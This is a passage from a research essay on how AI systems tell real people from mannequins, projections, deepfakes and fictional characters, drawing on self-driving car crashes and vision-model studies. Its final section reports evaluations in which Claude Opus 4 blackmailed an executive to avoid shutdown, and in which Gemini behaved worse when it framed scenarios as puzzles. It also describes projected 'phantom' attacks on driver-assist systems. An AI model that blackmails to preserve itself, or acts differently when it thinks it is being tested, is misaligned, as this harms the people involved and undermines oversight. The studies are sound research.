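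Other work finds that these models represent images and text partly separately. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, traced how features affect one another in Gemma 3, an open Google model. Features that combine how something looks with what it means appeared only from about layer 20 of the 34 in the model's language part. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that some neurons respond mainly to images, some mainly to text, and some to both. Those that respond to both usually represent the same thing in each, such as doughnuts. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports that the concepts researchers extract from CLIP-like models tend to be active for images only or for text only.

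*Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) gives one of the few examples that involve people. In CLIP, an image feature for "policeman" and the text feature that tends to be active with it had a cosine distance of 0.50, or an angle of 60 degrees. Identical directions would have a distance of 0 and unrelated ones about 1, so the two features are clearly related but are not one concept.

This separation creates a risk that the pessimistic reading overlooks. If a model learned concern from text, and the concern attached to the textual side of "person", it might carry over only weakly to someone seen on camera, and the model could then miss people it should care about. None of these studies measured concern, so we don't know whether this happens.

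Yang and colleagues also examined why Gemma miscounts the fingers on a six-fingered hand. The vision part of the model emphasised a generic hand, which strongly activated features for "five", and those features overrode the model's ability to count. A similar bias toward the typical case could affect how a model processes the burned face in Yudkowsky's example, though Yang and colleagues studied only one model and relied on people to interpret its features.

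### How far separately trained models agree

The partial separation inside a single model fits the earlier evidence on convergence, where text and image models matched on broad categories but not on fine distinctions. More detailed captions narrow this gap but don't close it. Koepke and colleagues tested captions of up to 500 words and found that the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that compares the full ordering of similarities between pictures, agreement between image and text models reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two good vision models. The two kinds of model seem to arrange details differently even when both have them.

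The best recent evidence for convergence comes from an experiment that moves a concept from one model to another. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) gave each word a vector, v = Jᵀu, where u is the vector a model uses to score that word at its output and J is the average effect of a small change at an earlier layer on the last layer. The vector v is the change at the earlier layer that does most to make the model produce the word. They then fitted a rotation to line up one model's vectors with another's, using 1,446 words and excluding those they planned to test.

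Researchers took the vector for "elephant" minus the vector for "dog" from a model trained only on text, rotated it, and added it to the activity of a vision-language model processing a photograph of a dog. The vision-language model then labelled the animal an elephant. In another test, they put two photographs of the same kind of object side by side and altered the activity for only one of them. The model named the new object for that photograph alone in 92% of tests, compared with 0.05% without the change. The two models must share something in how they use the concept of an elephant, which a correlation between their representations could not show.

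Because the vision-language model had learned from pictures with text, Murphy and Brostow repeated the test with image classifiers that had not been trained on text. The transfer worked in all 437 pairings of a classifier with a language model, but with only about a fifth of the effect of the receiving model's own vector. Two-thirds of that effect also went to closely related categories. Vision networks trained without labels showed no such agreement. This convergence seems to depend on training a model to sort things into human categories, and it is again strongest for broad ones. Murphy and Brostow did not test any pair as close as a person and a waxwork, which are much more alike than an elephant and a dog.

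### Faces where nobody is there

Pareidolia is a harder test, because the picture contains the arrangement of a face but no face. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) used photographs of things in which people see faces, such as electrical outlets and wood grain. For each face they made three controls: another part of the same photograph, the face region cut into tiles and shuffled, and a patch of its average colour. They asked six vision models to classify each image as a human, animal, cartoon or alien face, or as none of these.

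The table shows how often four of the models answered "human". It covers 400 illusory faces that human annotators had judged to look like something other than a human.

| Model | Illusory face | Elsewhere in the photo | Shuffled tiles | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59% | 12% | 25% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51% | 52% | 59% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 5% | under 1% | under 1% | 0% |
| CLIP (smaller version) | 19% | 28% | 86% | 31% |

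LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL have similar results in the first column, but only LLaVA-1.5 was responding to the face. Qwen2-VL called every blank patch human. When Chen and colleagues asked it to describe 20 such patches, it described a person each time, and it did the same when they gave it no image. Its "human" answers seem to have come from habits of language. The wording of the question also had a large effect on LLaVA-1.5. It called 11% of the illusory faces human when given only the category names, and 59% when the question described each category as a kind of face.

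These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the label "human face" in this test describes how a face looks, not whether a person is there. The error is also avoidable, since SmolVLM recognised nearly all real faces and rarely called an illusory one human. Chen and colleagues suggest that models learn the word "face" from captions in which nearly every face belongs to a person. If they are right, more pictures of the same kind would not help, and models would need examples of faces that belong to nobody.

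Specialised face detectors almost never make this mistake. One accepted only about 1% of the illusory faces. But *Seeing Faces in Things* (2024), which introduced the collection of photographs, found that also training detectors on animal faces closed roughly half the gap between detectors and humans in sensitivity to illusory faces. A detector that accepts a wider range of real faces will probably also accept more things that are not faces. That may be acceptable in an AI meant to care about people, since missing a person is usually worse than mistaking an object for one.

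### The missing test

People at first respond to an illusory face much as they do to a real one, then correct themselves within about a quarter of a second, according to brain research cited in *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* (Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld, 2025). Nobody appears to have published a test of whether AI models contain anything like this correction, an internal signal that distinguishes a person from a depiction of one.

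Cohen and colleagues come closest. They collected about 1,200 images in 16 categories, including cats, spiders and cars but not people. Roughly 700 showed look-alikes such as toys, statues and drawings. For each category, they subtracted CLIP's average representation of the real things from its average representation of the look-alikes. They averaged these differences over 15 categories and used the resulting direction to sort images in the sixteenth into real things and look-alikes. This was right 88% of the time, compared with about 58% for always guessing "look-alike". Moving the representation of a real cat's picture along this direction eventually produced a caption about a ceramic cat.

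So CLIP carries some general information about whether a thing is real, and this information also applies to categories that weren't used to find the direction. The 88% is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best of several cut-off points. The direction may also reflect style, since toys and drawings differ from wildlife photographs in lighting and background. Every "real" cat in the collection was a photograph, so the test shows that CLIP can distinguish a picture of a cat from a picture of a statue, but it doesn't test whether CLIP can distinguish a cat from a picture of one.

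A robot experiment tested that last distinction with laundry detergent. *PointVLA* (2025) reports that robots relying on flat images reached for a photograph of a bottle on a screen, one of them repeatedly. A version with three-dimensional data detected that there was no bottle. A better sensor solved the problem in this case, but it would help less with a mannequin, which is as three-dimensional as a person.

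A test for people could combine these methods.

1. Film an actor in a room, a mannequin in the same clothes and pose, and a life-size photograph of the actor. Also film the room with the actor hidden behind a screen but casting a visible shadow, and again with nobody there. Write matching sentences, such as one about a guard by a door and one about a statue of a guard.
2. Look for a direction in the model's activity that separates people from depictions. Find it using some kinds of likeness, such as mannequins, and test it on others, such as photographs. A direction that only tracks human appearance will group the hidden actor with the empty room.
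3. Check whether a direction found in the sentences also sorts the films.
4. Give the model a choice of whom to protect, then steer it along the direction and see whether the choice changes. Steering by the same amount in random directions would serve as a control.

Researchers need to keep matched scenes together when they divide the data, or a probe could succeed by recognising the room. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of false alarms about hazards on building sites, does this with 355 pairs of images. It also explains why the last step is necessary. A successful probe shows that information is available inside a model, but not that the model uses it.

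If no direction passes the second step, the model may not be able to tell people from likenesses, and better sensors or more varied examples might help. If one passes but steering along it doesn't change the model's choices, the model represents the distinction but doesn't use it when choosing whom to protect. The most encouraging result would be a model that protects the hidden actor over the mannequin, and reverses its choice when steering makes it identify the mannequin as the person. Its protection would then depend on which figure it identifies as the person, although it would still give the same protection to a mannequin that it mistook for one.

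## Mannequins, projected figures and pedestrians in self-driving cars

Cars encounter visible people, mannequins and hidden people on ordinary streets. Machines have had to protect people through sensors for longer in driving than in any other field. Volvo began selling a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians in 2010, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. After some of these cars killed or badly injured people, investigators published unusually detailed accounts of what the software did.

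These accounts are about how self-driving cars recognize people. Engineers decided that the cars should brake for pedestrians, so stopping for someone is no evidence that a car cares about them. The accounts are still useful because an AI that did care about people would have to detect them with similar sensors and would probably learn from similar labels.

### What counts as a pedestrian

A pedestrian detector learns from street scenes in which annotators have drawn boxes around people. nuScenes, one of the most widely used collections, contains 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. The instructions published with its software tools describe an adult pedestrian as an adult moving around the cityscape, and tell annotators to treat mannequins as adult pedestrians too. Training on these labels would therefore penalize a detector for classifying mannequins and people differently. *nuScenes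 Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the contractor Scale AI drew the boxes and the nuScenes team then checked the class of every object. Because such checks enforce the instructions, they would leave a mannequin labelled as an adult pedestrian.

Annotators for the public dataset of Waymo, the driverless taxi company, follow the opposite rule and do not label mannequins, statues, billboards, posters or reflections of people. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (Vats, Rathee and Davis, 2025) reprints their instructions. *CityPersons* (2017), a set of labels for street scenes in 27 cities, takes a middle course. Its annotators searched each picture for fake humans, such as statues and people on posters, and marked those areas to be ignored. A detector that reports a person there is neither rewarded nor penalised, and the areas aren't used as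 examples of background in training, so the detector never learns from these labels that a statue is not a person. Another European collection gives posters and reflections their own class. When its makers counted detections of them as errors, these were among the hardest false alarms to remove.

The nuScenes rule makes sense for a car because hitting a person is far worse than stopping needlessly. Suppose p is the probability that a figure in the road is a person, L is the harm of hitting a person and c is the harm of stopping. Braking is worthwhile whenever p × L is greater than c. If hitting someone is 100,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake even when it is 99.99% sure that the figure is a mannequin.

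However, if a car brakes hard on a motorway, the driver behind may hit it, and drivers may switch off a system that keeps stopping for nothing. In February 2022 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation covering about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of unexpected braking. Mannequins contribute little to this problem because most stand in shop windows, not in the road.

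The calculation supports braking for mannequins, but that doesn't require labeling them as people. Annotators could give mannequins their own label, and engineers could make the car brake for both mannequins and people. This would take slightly more work, but it would keep information that is lost when the two share a label. A car rarely needs that information, but a rescue robot would need it badly if it had to choose between a mannequin in the window of a burning shop and a customer lying behind the counter.

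Written rules don't guarantee consistent labels, either. Vats and colleagues found that Waymo's published labels often break Waymo's own rules, sometimes following a rule in one frame and breaking it in another frame of the same scene. They therefore collected 101 images with labels that followed the rules, and tested whether Google's Gemini 2.5 could outline the pedestrians in them. Giving the model the full rules instead of the single word "pedestrian" raised the average overlap with the correct outlines only from 68% to 69%. The overlap reached 81% when the researchers supplied only the rules relevant to each picture and had the model criticise and correct its first attempt. The score also depends on handbags, umbrellas and the exact edges of each outline, so it doesn't show how many mannequins the model got right. But the result suggests that a model follows rules about likenesses better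 if a second step checks its answers against them.

Some real people are missing from the labels too. Under Waymo's rules, annotators leave an object unlabelled if they can't tell from the camera image whether it is a pedestrian. Someone entirely hidden behind a van gets no label, as in the made-up example of 1,000 street scenes. The nuScenes annotators also used lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, so they could label a person the camera had missed. Fong and colleagues consider this unfair to systems that use only cameras. But it is an advantage for teaching a machine to protect people, because the label no longer depends only on the picture. The nuScenes team did discard any box without a lidar or radar reading, so anyone hidden from every sensor was still missing from the data.

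Cleaning up training data can make a detector miss more people. *Ambiguous Annotations* (2024) reports an experiment that left out the figures hardest to identify as human or not. The detector scored better overall and raised fewer false alarms, but it missed slightly more people, mostly those partly hidden.

Detectors are also trained on far more examples of some groups of people than others. According to the data card *NuScenes Dataset*, nuScenes has about a hundred times as many boxes for adult pedestrians (208,240) as for children (2,066). (The same person can appear in many boxes, and the adult figure includes any mannequins.) Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, labelled more than 90,000 people across six collections and found that children and wheelchair users were extremely rare. Children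 are also harder to detect because they look smaller than adults at the same distance, and detectors do worse on small figures. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors and found that the miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. An adult-sized mannequin may therefore be more likely than a real child to be detected as a person.

### Certifying cars on dummies

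Regulators test pedestrian braking with dummies because they can't drive cars at people. In May 2024 NHTSA adopted a safety standard, FMVSS 127, that requires automatic emergency braking, including for pedestrians, on all new cars and light trucks. In a series of tests, some in the dark, the car has to stop without touching an adult or child dummy. In one test, a child dummy runs out from behind parked cars. Later that year, a Federal Register notice, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), corrected an error in that test.

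The standard is still in place, but its future is uncertain. Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a law firm's account from 2026, reports that manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply. A legal challenge to the standard has been on hold since February 2025 while the government reviews it. In Europe, the safety rating programme Euro NCAP has scored cars on braking for pedestrian dummies since 2016, and its 2026 rules make crash avoidance a separate category. A car can go on sale with a poor Euro NCAP rating, whereas the US standard will be a legal requirement.

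The test dummies have moving legs, and their makers design them to look like people to both cameras and radar. A car that recognised the dummy as plastic and drove on would fail the test, although it would have endangered nobody, so manufacturers have some reason not to make their cars distinguish people from good likenesses. FMVSS 127 also includes two tests for false alarms, in which the car has to pass over a steel plate and between two parked cars without braking hard. Neither involves anything that looks like a person, so manufacturers have no reason to make their cars tell the two apart.

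Crash records can show whether cars that pass tests with dummies also protect people. In *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk*, Jessica Cicchino (2022) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, compared cars with and without pedestrian braking. Cars with it had 27% fewer crashes with pedestrians and 30% fewer pedestrian crashes that caused injuries. This is good evidence that what cars learn to do for dummies carries over to people. But Cicchino found no benefit on unlit roads at night, and about three-quarters of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. The IIHS pedestrian tests at that time all took place in daylight, so a car could get the top rating without being able to detect anyone at night.

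In a later study, published in January 2025, IIHS researchers drove three 2023 models towards an adult dummy crossing a road at night, varying the street lighting and the dummy's clothing. Some outfits had the reflective material that road workers wear. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester hit it only once. Those percentages include runs with plain dark clothing, but the Honda and the Mazda generally responded worse to reflective clothing. Reflective strips help human drivers see a person from much further away, but they can make that person harder for a machine to recognise. The strips may break up the body shape that the software has learned, though the study tested whole cars and couldn't establish the cause. The Subaru's result shows that carmakers could have avoided the problem with sensors already on sale.

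Dummy tests also led to a public dispute about Tesla. In August 2022 the Dawn Project, a campaign group founded by the software entrepreneur Dan O'Dowd, released a video of a Tesla Model 3 repeatedly hitting a stationary child-sized mannequin. The group said the car was running Tesla's Full Self-Driving software and hit the mannequin at an average of 25 miles per hour. Tesla called the video defamatory and demanded its removal, and some Tesla supporters questioned whether the software had been on. O'Dowd had a conflict of interest, since his company sells software to other carmakers. In June 2025 his group and other campaigners staged a similar demonstration in Austin, in which a Tesla drove past a stopped school bus and hit child-sized dummies in eight runs.

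Supporters could also object that the software had recognised the mannequin as a mannequin. A test that uses only dummies can't rule this out, because the car would drive on whether it missed the figure or correctly identified it as a dummy. This is a reasonable objection to treating the result as proof that the car would hit a real child, but a weak defence of the car, which should not run into any solid object the size of a child.

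Some Tesla owners tried to settle the question by using real children. Tad Park, an investor, drove his Model 3 towards one of his own children at about 8 miles per hour, and the car stopped. Another owner, in North Carolina, ran a test with his 11-year-old son. YouTube removed Park's video, and NHTSA warned people never to test vehicles on real people, especially children. These tests were dangerous and showed very little. A car that would hit one child in a hundred could still stop in a few low-speed tests, and nobody could run enough trials to find out.

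Anyone who trains or tests a machine on the cases that separate people from their likenesses faces this difficulty, because the examiner can't let the machine miss a real person. The examiner can use a likeness instead, which brings back the ambiguity between people and likenesses, or wait for accidents and study those. Developers also use simulated pedestrians, and they record the machine's decisions without letting it control anything, for instance while a human drives. But a machine that isn't in control can't learn how people would have responded to it.

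### Figures made of light

A projected figure can make a car detect a pedestrian where there is none, the opposite of the error caused by reflective clothing. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested these "phantoms", as they called them, on two commercial systems, Tesla's Autopilot and the Mobileye 630. When they projected the image of a person onto the road in front of a Tesla Model X, the car slowed from 18 to 14 miles per hour. They also inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for less than half a second, which was too brief for most drivers to notice, and the Tesla stopped.

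The Tesla also had radar, which could have contradicted the camera because a picture on the road doesn't return an echo like a pedestrian's. Nassi and colleagues suggest that the designers had chosen to err on the side of caution, so the car reacted to what the camera detected even when no other sensor confirmed it. An extra sensor can rule out a likeness only if the software lets its readings override those of the other sensors.

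The researchers proposed a remedy that needs no new hardware. Four small neural networks assess a detected object's surroundings, surface, brightness and depth respectively, and a fifth combines their outputs. The system identified nearly all the phantoms in their tests, but those tests used road signs. People vary far more than road signs do, so the same method might wrongly reject real people more often than real signs.

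Different sensors rule out different likenesses. The table compares lidar with a thermal camera.

| What the car encounters | Does lidar show that it is not a person? | Does a thermal camera? |
|---|---|---|
| Figure projected onto the road | Yes, the road is flat there | Usually, the light barely warms the road |
| Person on a poster or screen | Yes, the surface is flat | Usually, the heat is not person-shaped |
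| Reflection in a shop window | Not reliably, glass also reflects laser pulses | Not reliably, glass also reflects body heat |
| Mannequin or statue | No | Usually, unless the sun has warmed it |
| Heated mannequin | No | No |

Neither sensor helps much to detect the person behind the van, and both introduce new errors. On a very hot day a person may be no warmer than the road, and a thick coat hides much of the body's heat. Radar produces false echoes on wet roads and in windows, and Fong and colleagues say these often confused inexperienced annotators.

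How often a car misses people or stops unnecessarily depends on how its software combines its sensors. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 5% of people, and their mistakes are independent. If the car brakes when either sensor reports a person, it misses only 0.25% of people (0.05 × 0.05), but it also stops for everything that either sensor mistakes for a person. If it brakes only when both report a person, it ignores most projected figures and posters, but it misses 9.75% of people (1 − 0.95²), nearly twice as many as with one sensor alone. In practice, the mistakes are not independent because rain and obstructions affect both sensors, so the benefit of the first rule is smaller.

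Adding sensors to stop a machine from caring about likenesses can therefore make it miss more people. For a car, the earlier comparison of harms favours braking when either sensor reports a person. The same would be true of most machines that protect people, as long as protecting a few mannequins as well does little harm.

### A pedestrian whom the software never identified

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, and a human operator sat at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, later reconstructed how the software had classified her.

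| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it expected or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detected her; she was not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other object | Expected her to stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Expected her to stay still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Expected her to stay still, or to continue along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Expected her to stay still |
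| 1.5 | Other object | Partly in the car's path; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Began to slow down and sounded an alert |

The sensors detected something in the road more than five seconds before impact, which was ample time to stop. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, its design did not account for pedestrians who cross the road outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it also stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so she repeatedly registered as a new, stationary object even though she was moving steadily across the road.

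Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently or swerve for no reason. When the software detected an emergency, it waited for a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The delay reduced needless stops but put people at greater risk when the car really was about to hit them. The engineers relied on the operator to take over in those cases, but she had been watching a video on her phone. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

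The Volvo that Uber had converted had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. These results come from the manufacturer, but they suggest that a much simpler system, with only one task, would probably have saved her life. Uber's software had to identify an object before it could predict what the object would do.

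A person pushing a bicycle is not very unusual, and Waymo's labelling rules explicitly require annotators to label the person and leave the bicycle out of the box. Such a rule would have helped with classification, but it wouldn't have been necessary if the software had tracked one moving object throughout and avoided it whatever it was. That design is safer for a car. It is less useful for a machine that has to do more than avoid collisions, because the machine has to recognise that a person is there before it can help them.

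### A person underneath the car

In the second crash, on 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a Nissan driven by a person hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked too late to avoid running her over, then stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

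Cruise commissioned an engineering analysis from the consultancy Exponent and published it in January 2024. Exponent found that the software had detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact. The car was designed to pull out of traffic after a minor collision of that kind. A camera on the left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them as part of a person. The car finally stopped because her body interfered with a rear wheel and the software treated the odd wheel speeds as a mechanical fault.

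Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that a collision had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating. A human would not need to see the woman to work out where she was, because someone who had just been in front of the car and was no longer visible was very probably underneath it. The software had much of the same evidence (an earlier view of a pedestrian, an impact, a pair of legs and a wheel that turned strangely) but never connected it to a single person who was still there.

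The Cruise car had the varied evidence that the common-cause argument relies on, but its software did not find the single explanation for it. This is only a limited counterexample, because engineers had built the software in separate parts, including one that classified collisions, rather than training one network to explain everything at once. A more unified system might do better. But the crash shows that extra sensors aren't enough to produce such an explanation, even when it would be obvious to a human.

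The car was also touching a person, and the wheel responded abnormally when the car started moving again. The software treated this as information about the car. Physical contact helps a machine detect people only if its software allows for the possibility that a person is causing the sensor readings.

### What has improved by 2026

Both companies corrected the specific faults. Before selling its self-driving unit in 2020, Uber removed the one-second delay and made its software keep an object's history when the classification changed. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to make them stay in place after a crash like the one in San Francisco. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service a year later.

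The best evidence of wider progress comes from Waymo, whose cars combine cameras, lidar and radar. In a 2025 paper, the Waymo researcher Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared 56.7 million miles driven without a human at the wheel with the record of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The company analysed its own cars, and matching them with human drivers on similar roads requires some judgement, but the difference is too large for modest errors to explain. Because the comparison was based on injuries rather than the detector's agreement with labels, a car that was good only at recognising pictures of pedestrians would not have done well.

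Self-driving cars still have difficulty with people hidden from view. On 23 January 2026, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo taxi hit the child, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car detected the child as soon as any part of them was visible and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. It estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a street beside a school at drop-off time. A careful driver would have slowed down before seeing any child, because at that time and place there was likely to be one behind the parked cars.

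## Deepfakes and real people taken for fakes

Nearly everything shaped like a person in front of a self-driving car is a person. An AI that meets people through video calls, uploaded photographs and voice messages can't rely on that. Until recently, almost every realistic picture of a face started with a real person. But image and video generators learn statistical patterns from a huge number of recordings, then produce a new face, voice or clip from random numbers and a written description, with nobody in front of a camera. So looking like a person is good evidence of being one only where generated figures are rare.

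Generators also weaken the common-cause argument. A single program can now produce a face, a voice and lip movements that fit together, which explains the fit about as simply as a person being there would. Adding another kind of trace helps only until generators can produce it too. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) suggests using detectors' results to measure how realistic generated video is, so developers could train the next generator to remove the flaws detectors rely on.

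The word "deepfake" covers several situations. A clip may show somebody who has never existed, or a real person saying things they never said. A real person may also be speaking through a generated face or voice, as some people do after losing their speech to illness. A perfect detector would report that such a voice is synthetic, and a system that took "synthetic" to mean that nobody was there would miss a real person.

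### How often people and models get it wrong

For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 271 real clips, each showing one person speaking, for example at a podium or in an interview, and made 2,420 matching fakes with seven recent video generators. They then showed five-second clips from this collection and two others, without sound, to about 118 volunteers by their estimate, mostly students at technical universities. Half the clips in each session were fake, but nobody told the volunteers this.

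| Collection | Fakes passed as real | Real people called fake |
|---|---|---|
| DF26 (whole scenes from recent generators) | 47.4% | 24.0% |
| CelebDF++ (face swaps and animated faces) | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| DeepSpeak v2 (deepfakes made with sound) | 30.2% | 27.2% |

Viewers mistook fakes from the newer generators for real people far more often, but they called real people fake about as often as before. With one generator that started from a real clip's first frame, viewers called 25% of the fakes fake, about the same share as for genuine clips, so they could not tell the two apart.

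Short, silent clips give viewers little evidence of whether a video is real. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), people judged 108 of 390 deepfakes real (28%) and 82 of 390 real videos fake (21%). They were equally confident about both kinds. Mistaking real videos for fakes can be rarer. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), people called only 9.6% of the genuine clips in one category fake.

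Practice may not make people less likely to mistake real people for fakes. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), 110 people judged videos again after receiving corrections. They improved mainly by catching more fakes, and called real people fake as often as before. They also overestimated their own accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Individuals differ widely in how suspicious they are. In *SynCred-Bench* (2026), which isn't limited to pictures of people, 18 judges called between 12% and 68% of genuine images fake.

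Specialised software did no better on the new videos. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors, all trained on an older collection of manipulated faces. They measured how often a detector gives a random fake a higher "fake" score than a random real clip, so guessing would score 50%. The nine scored between 44% and 70% on DF26, although several had scored above 85% on CelebDF++. The researchers then retrained the best detector on clips from one newer generator. Its score rose to at least 93% on three of the four commercial generators but stayed at about 70% on the fourth, and retraining on a different generator's clips lowered its average score. Old training data explains much of the failure, but developers can't fix that until they have well-chosen examples of the new fakes.

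General-purpose multimodal models, which take both pictures and text, have had mixed results at telling real images from generated ones. *Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, 2026) tested six of them on 50 real portraits and 350 generated ones. Judging one picture at a time, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right 78.8% of the time, and the weakest model, Seed 1.6, was right 56.8% of the time. On portraits made by Google's Gemini 3, the six averaged 50.4%. These scores don't separate real portraits judged fake from generated ones judged real. In *DFBench* (2025), accuracy was generally lower on generated images than on real ones, so mistaking a fake for a real image was the more common error.

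Salamon and colleagues also showed each model a real portrait beside a generated one and asked which was fake. Every wrong answer labels a real person as fake. GPT-5.2 made this mistake in 17.5% of pairs. When the fakes came from Gemini 3, the older Gemini 2.5 made it in 79% of pairs, far above the 50% expected from guessing. It evidently detected some difference between the pictures but interpreted it backwards, perhaps because the generated portraits were closer to what it had learned to treat as a good photograph. Newer models may do better, but they will also have to judge portraits from newer generators.

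### When most of the faces are generated

Suppose an AI receives 10,000 video messages that appear to come from people who need help, 9,000 of which are generated. The table compares a detector that correctly identifies 95% of real people and 95% of generated ones with judges who make mistakes as often as the viewers of DF26.

| | 95% detector | DF26 viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Real people accepted | 950 | 760 |
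| Real people called fake | 50 | 240 |
| Generated figures accepted | 450 | 4,266 |
| Generated figures called fake | 8,550 | 4,734 |
| Chance that an accepted figure is real | 68% | 15% |

If the AI helps only those the detector classifies as real, it ignores 50 people who need help, and nearly a third of its help goes to fakes. Both numbers come from a detector that did far better than the human viewers.

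Taking the base rate into account can make matters worse. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an accepted figure is real are the odds before the check, multiplied by how much more often the detector accepts real people than generated ones:

(1,000 / 9,000) × (0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.1, or a 68% chance.

If 99% of the messages are generated, the odds that an accepted message is real fall to (100 / 9,900) × 19 ≈ 0.19, which is a 16% chance. An AI that always chose the likelier answer would judge every message fake, even those the detector accepted. It would be right 99% of the time but would misjudge all 100 real people. With this detector, the AI would judge every message fake whenever more than 95% of them are generated.

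Such a system should therefore weigh the harm of each mistake as well as its probability, as with a car's decision to brake, rather than aim for the most accurate verdict. In the original example, a message that the detector rejects still has a 0.6% chance of coming from a real person (50 out of 8,600). If ignoring a real emergency is 1,000 times as bad as looking into a false one, the AI should look into the rejected messages too.

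A serious objection to being that generous is that generated messages cost almost nothing to make, and a system that responds to all of them will attract more. Braking for mannequins doesn't have this effect. Helping a fake can also hurt a real person, as when a grandmother sends her savings to a generated grandson. The sensible threshold for treating a figure as real depends on what the system is about to do. Refraining from threatening or humiliating a figure is easy, so even a small chance that the figure is real should be enough. Sending money or the only ambulance needs a better check that the person is real. Using a single verdict of "real" or "fake" for both kinds of decision would make one of them worse.

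Using the detector's verdict in training would be even riskier. A training signal that counted only what happened to people the detector accepted as real would be circular in the same way as Hibbard's 2004 design.

### Treating real people as characters

An AI can also treat real people as invented without judging any pictures. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes how its author, who writes a newsletter about current AI news, asked Gemini 3 to edit an article. In its reasoning, the model treated the article as fiction, partly because its instructions gave the date as November 2025, which it took to be in the future. In another exchange, a Gemini model concluded that search results about the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk were almost certainly simulated. Because a model's training data ends at some date, this error is especially likely with people who become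 newsworthy later.

In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, led by Aengus Lynch, Claude Opus 4 played an email assistant at an invented company. It read emails showing that an executive called Kyle was about to shut it down and was having an affair. The researchers told it to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or in real use. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of the runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test.

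The model harmed Kyle more than eight times as often when it said the situation was real as when it said it was a test. We would expect the opposite if its concern had depended mainly on whether it thought a person was real. But this doesn't show that the model had no concern for him. A wish to survive could produce these numbers, because a real situation meant a real shutdown. So could a wish to pass the test, because the model would behave better if it thought it was being examined. The researchers also sorted the runs by what the model said and did not assign its beliefs at random, and the model may have been more likely to notice the test in runs where it was already reasoning cautiously.

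The question itself may have suggested to the model that it was being tested. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) added a similar question to scenarios about covering up crimes. GPT-5.2 answered that it was in an evaluation 7 times out of 10, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so consistently. The transcripts showed that models took the question as a sign of testing. A better experiment on concern would keep the shutdown real in both versions and change only whether "Kyle" was an employee or an automated account.

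A model can also behave worse when it treats a scenario as artificial. Researchers at Google DeepMind compared Gemini's actions in three sets of scenarios, including a version of the Kyle story, with how it described those scenarios in its reasoning. Gemini acted unethically less often than usual when it described the scenario as a safety test or a trap, and more often when it described it as a puzzle or a simulation it was playing along with. In one run, it described blackmailing Kyle as the puzzle's solution. The researchers have no direct evidence that these interpretations caused the behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably refused to act unethically in the same scenarios.

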